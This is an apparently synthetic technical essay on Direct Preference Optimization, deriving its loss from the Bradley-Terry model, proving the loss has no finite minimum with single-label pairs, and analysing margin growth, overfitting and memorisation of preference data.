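# Why DPO has no natural stopping point: unbounded margins and memorised preference pairs

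## What DPO trains and how its progress is measured

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to make a model's answers resemble those that people prefer. RLHF first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards writing responses that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons with a single loss function. When each comparison has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit them all, that loss has no finite minimum, so the people running the training have to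 decide when to stop.

DPO comes late in a model's training. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), developers usually pre-train a model to predict text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on preferences. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models of 2025 that went through DPO, but considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one. Lambert says most laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

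### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (the "winner") and a rejected response y_l (the "loser"). The *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's open-source training library gives a very short example, in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Zeng and colleagues give a more typical pair, in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and let the professor deal with it.

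Real datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used a collection of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in two responses and a label marking the one a human preferred. Strong language models, rather than humans, label much of the preference data now in use.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The product of a hundred such probabilities is usually tiny, so DPO uses natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of -100 is normal, and a 100-token response has it if the model gave each token a probability of about 0.37.

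To get from labels to a loss, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%, but no finite difference gives 100%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to theories of choice in which a judge perceives each reward with random noise and picks whichever looks larger. Under these theories, about one judge in twenty will pick the worse response even when the rewards differ by 3.

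### From the reward to the loss

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then searches for the language model π that maximises

average reward - β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The positive constant β (some papers write τ) sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is necessary because the reward model's scores are no longer accurate far from the reference model, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

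DPO starts from the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by -β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Those scaled values do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum over all possible responses, Z(x). The quantity to minimise is then a KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, plus a constant that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore

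π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every response the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains on the right is the **implicit reward**, β times the log of a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Two more definitions make the result short. The **log-ratio gap** h is the change since the reference model in the log-probability of the chosen response, minus the same change for the rejected one:

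h = [log π(y_w|x) - log π_ref(y_w|x)] - [log π(y_l|x) - log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The **margin** is m = βh, which equals the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of the label in the dataset is σ(m). DPO minimises the negative log of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

loss = -log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(-m))

This formula has no separate term for the KL penalty, which enters only through β and π_ref in the margin. RLHF estimates the KL divergence on responses the model generates during training, whereas DPO generates no text during training.

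### A worked pair

Suppose β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues and the starting value in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*. Suppose also that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of -100 and the rejected one -110.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | -100 | -110 |
| Log-probability after training | -90 | -130 |
| Change | +10 | -20 |
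| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | +1 | -2 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both changes are zero. This gives h = 0, m = 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whatever its two log-probabilities. This model already made the chosen response about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as the rejected one, but that doesn't lower the starting loss. After training, h = 10 - (-20) = 30, m = 3 and the loss is log(1 + e^(-3)) = 0.049.

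The loss depends only on the gap. If the two log-probabilities had ended at -120 and -160, h would still be 30 and the loss still 0.049, even though the chosen response would have become less likely than at the start.

How strongly a pair affects training also depends on m. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, is weighted by σ(-m). In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.047. The weight stays above 0.5 for any pair that the model orders wrongly. When they removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

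β fixes the exchange rate between log-probability and margin. At β = 0.1 a margin of 3 takes a gap of 30; at β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a gap of 6 is enough. Lambert accordingly describes a large β as holding the model close to the reference and a small one as leaving it free to drift. That description presupposes that training ends at some particular margin, and the loss does not specify one.

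### What the training logs record

Someone running DPO usually watches four curves. The training loss is the average of log(1 + e^(-m)) over the pairs in recent batches, where m is a pair's margin. The held-out loss is the same average over pairs set aside from training. The margin curve is the average of m. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which Hugging Face's library logs as "rewards/accuracies".

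Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the log-probability of the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, is higher than it was under the reference model. A pair can therefore count as correct even if the rejected response is still more likely, as when its lead over the chosen response was 10 units of log-probability under the reference model and training has narrowed it to 9.

Early in a run, all the curves are near their starting points. A sample printout from Thinking Machines, about 8% of the way through a run, shows a loss of 0.684 and an accuracy of 57%. It also lists a margin of 0.002, which cannot be m as defined here, because a loss of 0.684 requires an average margin of at least 0.018. The printed rewards differ by 0.021, about ten times the listed margin. The most likely explanation is that the software multiplied by β a second time. Margins from different software need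 this kind of check before they are compared.

The average loss and the average margin can also rise together, because the loss weighs wrong orderings much more heavily than right ones. A pair at m = 3 has a loss of 0.049, while a pair at m = -3 has a loss of 3.049, about sixty times as much. For example, five held-out pairs, four at m = 1 and one at m = -1, have an average margin of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.513. Tripling every margin leaves accuracy at 80% and raises the average margin to 1.8, but it also raises the average loss to 0.649. On training pairs that were all at m = 1, the same tripling would cut the average loss from 0.313 to 0.049.

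During the first epoch, or full pass through the data, the training loss behaves much like a held-out loss, because the software computes it on each pair before the model has trained on that pair. From the second epoch on, it measures performance on pairs the model has already trained on.

None of these curves is computed from text that the trained model writes. To evaluate that text, researchers use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, and those from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, won 57%. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but with the better of two prompts it agreed with human raters on 67% of the DPO summaries, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65%).

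### Overfitting, over-optimisation and memorisation

Three things can go wrong as the training loss falls, and they call for different evidence.

A model overfits when a measure improves on the training pairs but worsens on held-out pairs, so any claim that a DPO run overfits needs to specify the measure. Hugging Face published a training log with *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model trained with three epochs of DPO. The held-out loss reached its minimum of 0.496 about a fifth of the way through the first epoch, then rose to 0.752 by the end of the third, while the training loss dropped to 0.005. Held-out accuracy only fell from 80% to 78% over the same period, so there was little overfitting by that measure.

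Over-optimisation occurs when a model's responses get worse while its training objective still improves. The idea comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against those. Past a certain point, the trained reward models' scores kept rising while the gold score fell. Testing on held-out pairs may not reveal this problem. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer, a model that learns to write at length will do well on new pairs from the same annotators, but users will get padded answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where both measurements concern the same task on different data, because in over-optimisation the metric itself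 was wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their win-rate curves and left open whether it was over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later documented over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods.

Memorisation means that the model stores particular pairs or their labels instead of learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks "green" as the better ending for "The sky is". A model that has learned to favour true statements will keep a negative margin on that pair. If a model has a positive margin on it but ranks similar pairs correctly, it has most likely stored the label. The zephyr log shows a less direct sign of memorisation. Training loss fell from 0.497 at the end of the first epoch to 0.092 shortly after the second began, when the model was training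 on the same pairs again, while held-out loss barely moved (0.529 to 0.537).

Lambert's textbook treats overfitting as memorisation. The two often occur together, but each can occur without the other. Tripling the margins in the five-pair example raised the held-out loss without the model storing anything about any single pair. A model can also store a mislabelled pair without losing accuracy on the rest.

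## Proof that the loss has no finite minimum

A smooth curve can reach its lowest point only where its slope is zero. For a single preference pair the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(-m)), where m is the margin, and its slope is

-e^(-m) / (1 + e^(-m)) = -σ(-m)

The sigmoid function σ is positive for every finite number, so the slope is negative at every finite margin, and raising the margin always lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, because 1 + e^(-m) is always greater than 1.

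| Margin m | Loss | Slope | Probability the model gives the label | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | -0.500 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | -0.119 | 88.1% | 20 |
| 4 | 0.018 | -0.018 | 98.2% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | -0.0025 | 99.75% | 60 |

The last step in the table, from a margin of 4 to a margin of 6, lowers the loss by only 0.016. At β = 0.1, that step requires the model to multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e^20, or about 485 million.

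The argument extends to a whole dataset if the model can order all the pairs correctly at once. Suppose a model stores one adjustable score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and that some set of changes to the reference model's scores makes every margin positive. Doubling those changes doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every pair. The changes can be doubled again without limit, so no finite setting of the scores minimises the loss. A neural network has no single control that scales all the margins this way, so for a language model the proof depends on the assumption that the model is flexible enough to keep raising them all together.

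### Certain preferences require infinite rewards

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reached the same conclusion by way of the reward. Suppose that everyone prefers y_1 to y_2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this preference a probability of 100% only if the difference between the two rewards is infinite. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the ratio of the two probabilities is

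π(y_2|x) / π(y_1|x) = [π_ref(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)] × e^(-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))/β)

As the reward difference goes to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero for any positive β. So the optimal model never generates y_2, even when β is very large and the KL penalty should keep it close to the reference.

The penalty weakens gradually as agreement rises. If a share p of judges prefers y_1, the reward difference is log(p / (1 - p)). At β = 1, 90% agreement shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of 9, 99% by a factor of 99 and 99.9% by a factor of 999. Azar and colleagues also object to the scale itself. Raising agreement from 50% to 73% adds one unit of reward, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, although few people would value the two increases equally.

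*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for entire datasets. Its Proposition 1 assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Training can then adjust each margin without changing the others, and for every β above zero, the total loss approaches its lower limit of zero only if every margin goes to infinity. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches this endpoint but cannot change the endpoint. With a larger β, a smaller log-ratio gap produces the same margin, so training slows down nearer to the reference model, but the slope of the loss never reaches zero at any finite margin. The endpoint determines only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not the chosen response's own probability.

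Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption of one parameter per response is more realistic for language models than it looks, because preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few, and the models have billions of parameters.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) restates the result and uses it to show that minimising the DPO loss can guarantee a correct ordering. If a finite set of pairs has labels that never contradict one another, a model with enough capacity drives the margins to infinity, and so puts every pair in the right order. This guarantee does not limit how far the model moves from the reference.

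### One label always looks certain

Few real preferences are unanimous, but a dataset with one label per pair makes them all look unanimous. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B. The correct reward difference is log 4, or about 1.39. With a single label, the observed agreement is 100% whichever response the label favours, so the best margin is infinite. One time in five, the label favours B, the less popular response, and training then raises its probability relative to A's without limit.

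A few more labels help less than expected. Three independent labels all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and ten all favour A about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Now suppose that ten labels split 8 to 2. The average loss on the pair is

0.8 × log(1 + e^(-m)) + 0.2 × log(1 + e^m)

and its slope is σ(m) - 0.8. This is zero when σ(m) = 0.8, at m = log 4 = 1.39. At β = 0.1 the best log-ratio gap is 13.9. The loss there is 0.500, and pushing further makes it worse: at a margin of 6 it would be 1.20. The two dissenting labels have given training a place to stop, and β now does what its users expect, since raising it to 0.5 would reduce the best gap to 2.8.

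Collecting more labels cannot make the reward difference finite where the preference really is certain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of mathematics, where developers often pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Every competent judge would choose the correct solution, so the infinite reward difference comes from the task itself. The paper adds that the two solutions often share many tokens, so heavily penalising the incorrect one can damage the model's general performance.

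### When a finite minimum exists

The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO uses, is also a standard way to rank sports teams. Statisticians worked out exactly when its estimates are finite long before DPO. Ford proved the condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) state it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Finite estimates exist if and only if there is no way to divide the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition using a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game. The estimates are finite if you can get from any team to any other by following the arrows.

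In DPO, the responses to one prompt are the teams and the labels are the games. The condition applies to each prompt separately, because the loss never compares responses to different prompts. A prompt with two responses and one label has only one game, so it never meets the condition. Conflicting labels on the same pair meet it, as does a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With one label for each of these pairs, the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, and DPO leaves the model at the reference.

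A dataset can also mix the two cases. If one prompt has labels split 8 to 2 and another has a single label, the margin on the first settles at 1.39 while the margin on the second grows without bound, so the loss for the whole dataset still has no minimum. Butler and Whelan note that when software for fitting these models reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some of the estimates are infinite. The same failure to converge is familiar from DPO runs.

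The proof assumes that the model can set each response's reward independently. A less flexible model can have a finite minimum even when no two labels conflict. For example, a model might have only one adjustable parameter, a preference for length. In one training pair the chosen response is ten tokens longer than the rejected one, and in another pair it is ten tokens shorter. Any change that raises the first margin lowers the second by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when the parameter is left unchanged.

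Logistic regression is the simplest model that uses this kind of loss. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) studied it on very large datasets with normally distributed features. They found a sharp threshold for the ratio of features to data points, above which, with probability one, no finite best fit exists. A language model with seven billion parameters has about 41,000 parameters for each of the 170,000 dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used. The comparison is only suggestive, because a language model is not a logistic regression on random features, but it makes it plausible that such a model can fit every label in a typical preference dataset.

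### Experiments with a handful of responses

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on a problem with no prompt, three possible responses (A, B and C) and a model with one score per response. The dataset had three labels, which preferred A over B, B over C and A over C. They trained for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine labels drawn with replacement, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO moved all the probability to A. Ford's condition predicts this, because A won both of its comparisons. The results varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals on their plots are hard to see.

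Their second experiment was meant to show the reverse case, in which DPO reduces a response's probability to zero because it never wins. The printed dataset cannot be right. Both the preprint, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), and the 2024 AISTATS version list two labels, A over B and B over A, with no comparison between A and C. With two opposite labels on one pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. C appears in neither label, so nothing in the loss would move its score. Trained on this dataset, DPO would stay at the reference model, apart from small fluctuations caused by random batches, yet Azar and colleagues report that it ignored the reference model completely.

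The intended labels may have been A over B and B over C. That would match the stated number of labels and the missing comparison between A and C, and Fisch and colleagues use the same kind of chain in their own test. But the chain would also drive A's probability to one, whereas Azar and colleagues describe this failure as milder than the first because it disturbs only one probability. Whatever labels the experiment used, a response that has lost at least one comparison and won none fails Ford's condition, and its best reward is minus infinity.

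A larger test in the appendix of the published version is more informative about overfitting, because its labels were pure noise. Azar and colleagues set up 1,000 responses that judges liked equally, so the correct policy was to keep the uniform reference model unchanged. They drew 1,000 random comparisons, so each response appears in two on average. By chance, about 23% of the responses lose every comparison they appear in, and another 23% win every one. After 60 epochs at the lower values of β, DPO had lowered the log-probability of some losing responses to about -57, compared with -6.9 under the reference model. Raising β did little to move the policy back towards uniform.

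Another test used four responses, and no preference between them was certain. The first response beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the third 75% of the time, and the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1 DPO favoured the first response, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. That explanation is incomplete, because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins if every pair is compared equally often and labels are plentiful, and this puts the fourth response on top. An uneven or small sample of labels probably contributed to the result.

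### What changes with unlimited data

If no preference is certain, collecting more labels will eventually produce some favouring each response in every pair, and the loss will then have a finite minimum. Azar and colleagues observed this with 100 equally good responses. As they increased the number of labels from 100 to 1,000, the distance between DPO's policy and the correct uniform policy shrank towards zero.

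Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, studied what DPO learns in this limit, assuming unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the model can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. DPO recovers the true reward if the model can express it; otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the annotators happened to compare.

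Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ. The model's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(-θ) and 1, so it can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets θ to match the reward difference between those two, which is 1. At β = 1 this gives θ close to 1 and probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. With an accurate reward model, RLHF on the same model would not have lowered the average reward.

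In this example the labels are clean and unlimited, and the best θ is finite. DPO can therefore make a model worse even when the margin stays bounded, so a poor result from a DPO run does not by itself show that an unbounded margin caused it. The margin grows without limit when the model is flexible enough to fit all the training labels, while the failure described by Gopalan and colleagues occurs when the model is too rigid to express the true reward. A language model can meet both conditions at once, because fitting a hundred thousand training pairs is much easier than representing an arbitrary reward over every response it could write.

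### Why a separate reward model stops short

RLHF trains its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so it faces the same infinite optimum. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first and second responses 1,000 times but the first and third only once. That one label favours the first response with probability 73% and the third with probability 27%. Either way, the best-fitting reward difference between them is infinite, and if the label favours the third response, the reward model places it infinitely far above the first. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for any number of labels above 500, there is a three-response problem in which the fitted reward model's loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%.

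Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as an equivalent of RLHF. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser. When each pair has only one label, the loss has no finite minimiser, so this theorem does not guarantee that the methods are equivalent, and the outcome depends on how people train each model.

Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, reward models underfit. Developers stop training early or add a penalty, which keeps the reward differences finite. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early example, trained reward models on human comparisons of short clips of behaviour. It used an ℓ2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared size of the network's weights, and the researchers adjusted the penalty's strength so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed 10% to 50% above the training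 loss. The penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so the penalised loss has a finite minimum. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the damage from mislabelled pairs but would not produce a finite minimum on its own, because the predicted probability of a label becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), where d is the reward difference, and this keeps rising with d towards 95%.

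More recent work mostly stops training early. *RLBFF* (2025) reports training Bradley-Terry reward models for one epoch because they are known to overfit after that. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also describes one epoch as common practice, but notes that several recent projects got strong results from two or more.

Once training of the reward model has stopped at a finite reward difference between two responses, the KL penalty in the second stage of RLHF works as intended. If that difference is 3, the optimal log-ratio gap is 3/β, and this target stays fixed however long the language model trains. Fisch and colleagues use the same fact in their alternative to DPO, which trains the language model to match the finite reward differences from a separate reward model.

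The protection depends on how the reward model is trained. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a KL term to the training objective to guarantee a finite optimum. Developers can also stop a DPO run early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. But RLHF has separate controls for how closely the reward model fits the labels and how far the language model then moves, whereas in DPO the stopping time affects both.

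## How fast the margin grows during training

The slope of the DPO loss never reaches zero, so an optimiser keeps raising the margin for as long as training runs. But the slope shrinks so quickly as the margin grows that each extra unit of margin takes much longer than the one before. The final margin therefore depends on the length of the run and the optimiser's settings.

### One pair on its own

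Consider gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, on a single preference pair. Let φ be the gradient of the log-ratio gap h, meaning the list of how much h changes per unit change in each parameter, and assume that φ stays constant. The loss has slope -σ(-m) in the margin m, and m = βh, so the parameters θ move at the rate

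dθ/dt = σ(-m) β φ

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. This movement raises h at the rate φ · dθ/dt and raises m at β times that rate:

dm/dt = β²‖φ‖² σ(-m) = K / (1 + e^m), where K = β²‖φ‖²

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 gives

m + e^m = 1 + Kt

| Margin reached | Kt from the start | Kt for the last two units of margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
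| 4 | 57.6 | 49 |
| 6 | 408 | 351 |
| 8 | 2,988 | 2,580 |

At first the margin grows almost linearly, at a rate of K/2. Once e^m is much larger than m, the margin is close to log(Kt), so every doubling of the training time adds about 0.69 to it. At β = 0.1, each doubling widens the log-ratio gap by about 6.9.

The assumption that φ is constant holds exactly for some simple models. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a model whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference model, are a weighted sum of fixed features minus a normalising term. This term cancels in the margin, as Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO, so the margin is linear in the weights. In a neural network, φ changes as the parameters change, so the equation is most accurate early in training.

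### How pairs compete for the gradient

A real dataset has thousands of pairs and one set of parameters, so training on one pair also moves the margins of others. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derived the equation for this in a simplified setting where each response is a single token and only the model's last layer changes. The margin of pair j grows in proportion to

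β² × the average over all training pairs i of σ(-m_i) C_ij

The coefficient C_ij measures how much pair i affects pair j. It is the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two prompts times the overlap between the pairs' labels. The overlap is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, -2 if the tokens are reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no tokens in common. The same formula gives the margin of a pair outside the training set, which changes only through the effect of the training pairs.

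Im and Li tested one prediction by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-2-7B on statements associated with different personas, such as "risk-averse". The model had to answer whether it would say each statement. They varied the number of personas from 1 to 16, and margins grew faster with fewer personas, on both training statements and new ones.

In this equation, only the weights σ(-m_i) change over time. As these weights fall for the pairs the model has fitted, the pairs it still orders wrongly make up a growing share of the gradient.

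This helps when those pairs are hard and correctly labelled, but the weight is just as high when the label is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the labels are mistakes and that the model has learned the correct rule, giving clean pairs a margin of 3 and mislabelled pairs a margin of -3. Each clean pair then has a weight of 0.047 and each mislabelled pair a weight of 0.953. The mislabelled pairs now supply 69% of the total weight, up from 10% at the start, and 87% of the remaining loss, so further training mostly pushes the model to fit the mistakes.

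Some variants of DPO change the weights for this reason. *FocalPO* (2025) gives the most weight to pairs with margins near zero and less to pairs with large negative margins. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own weight, partly to limit the effect of difficult pairs with wrong labels. Multiplying a pair's loss by a fixed positive number changes how fast its margin grows, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite margin.

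### What a smaller β does

With a smaller β, the same margin requires a larger log-ratio gap. At β = 0.01, even a margin of 2 requires a gap of 200.

A smaller β also slows the growth of the margin. K contains a factor of β², so under gradient descent, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 means the model takes 100 times as long to reach any given margin. Im and Li point out that the parameters have to change more at a small β to reduce the loss by the same amount, so slower margin growth does not imply that the model stays close to the reference.

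*ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that, for a closely related loss, increasing β makes the gradient fade faster on pairs the model already orders correctly and strengthens it on pairs ordered wrongly. At β = 0.8, a gap of only 2.5 gives a margin of 2, which reduces the pair's weight to 0.12.

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B for one epoch at several values of β, leaving the other settings unchanged. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 8.7% at β = 0.1 and 6.6% at β = 0.8, compared with 6.8% before DPO. Larger values of β probably did worse because each preference pair's weight in the gradient fell before the model had moved far, although a different learning rate might have changed the ranking.

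### Which solution training approaches

Many different parameter settings can order every pair correctly, and the loss can approach zero along many routes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which route gradient descent takes in logistic regression. Each training example there is a list of numbers x, the model is a list of weights w, and the margin is their product w · x. The loss is the same log(1 + e^(-m)) as in DPO. If some w gives every example a positive margin, and the learning rate is constant and small enough, then

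w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t is the number of steps. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles down. It approaches that of ŵ, the **maximum-margin separator**, which makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for weights of a given length.

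At large margins, the gradient weight σ(-m) is close to e^(-m), so an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the weight of one with a margin of 10. If the parameter vector w doubles in length, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually almost the whole gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, and they alone determine the direction of w.

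After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the error in the direction has fallen only as 1/log t for almost all datasets. Halving that error means squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. A model can therefore keep changing long after its training loss is close to zero. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) later proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that, under mild conditions on the data, the same direction and rates hold for any constant learning rate, even one so large that the loss goes up and down.

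The result depends on a loss that never becomes flat. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, contrast such a loss with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero beyond a fixed margin. Gradient descent on the hinge loss typically stops at a finite solution, and the starting point affects which solution it reaches.

### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves

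The maximum-margin separator orders every training example correctly but will usually get some new ones wrong. Soudry and colleagues show that even one such example in the held-out set makes the held-out loss grow at least as fast as log t.

Suppose ŵ gives one held-out example a margin of 0.5 and another a margin of -0.5. Ignoring the remainder ρ, their margins are 3.5 and -3.5 after a thousand steps, and 6.9 and -6.9 after a million. Between those two points, the loss on the correct example falls by 0.03, while the loss on the wrong one rises by 3.4. The model's answers on both examples stay the same, but it takes more than 100 such correct examples to offset the increase in loss from one wrong one.

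Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained to classify images from the CIFAR-10 dataset:

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The held-out loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by more than a quarter. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the loss rose because the weights grew, not because the classifier got worse, and advise using the held-out error to decide whether to stop.

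That advice is less safe for DPO. Doubling a classifier's weights doesn't change its predictions. Doubling every log-ratio gap in a language model also leaves accuracy unchanged, but it squares the factor by which training has changed the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. Since the model generates text by sampling from these probabilities, its output can change a great deal even when held-out accuracy stays nearly flat, as it did in the zephyr run.

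Larger weights do harm even in a classifier if people use its probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies models with enough parameters to fit all of their noisy training data. With early stopping, gradient descent produces well-calibrated probabilities, so events rated at 80% happen about 80% of the time. In the limit of infinite training, the probabilities are poorly calibrated and the loss on new data is unbounded, although the error rate may still approach the best possible.

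### Applying the theorem to DPO

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the theorem to DPO to explain why DPO changes only a small part of a model's parameters. They replace the margin of each pair with a linear approximation around the starting point:

m_i ≈ Φ_i · Δθ

Here Δθ is the total change in the parameters, and Φ_i is β times the gradient of the pair's log-ratio gap at the start of training. With Φ_i held fixed, DPO becomes logistic regression with Φ_i in place of x. Sasaki and Sato also assume that some Δθ makes every margin positive and that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It then follows directly from the theorem that the direction of Δθ approaches the maximum-margin direction for the vectors Φ_i, which is their Lemma 1.

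The total change is also a weighted sum of the Φ_i, where each pair's coefficient is the sum of its weight σ(-m_i) over the whole run. In the limit, only the support pairs determine the direction of this change. Mislabelled pairs that contradict what the model has learned from the rest are likely to be support pairs, because their margins are the hardest to raise.

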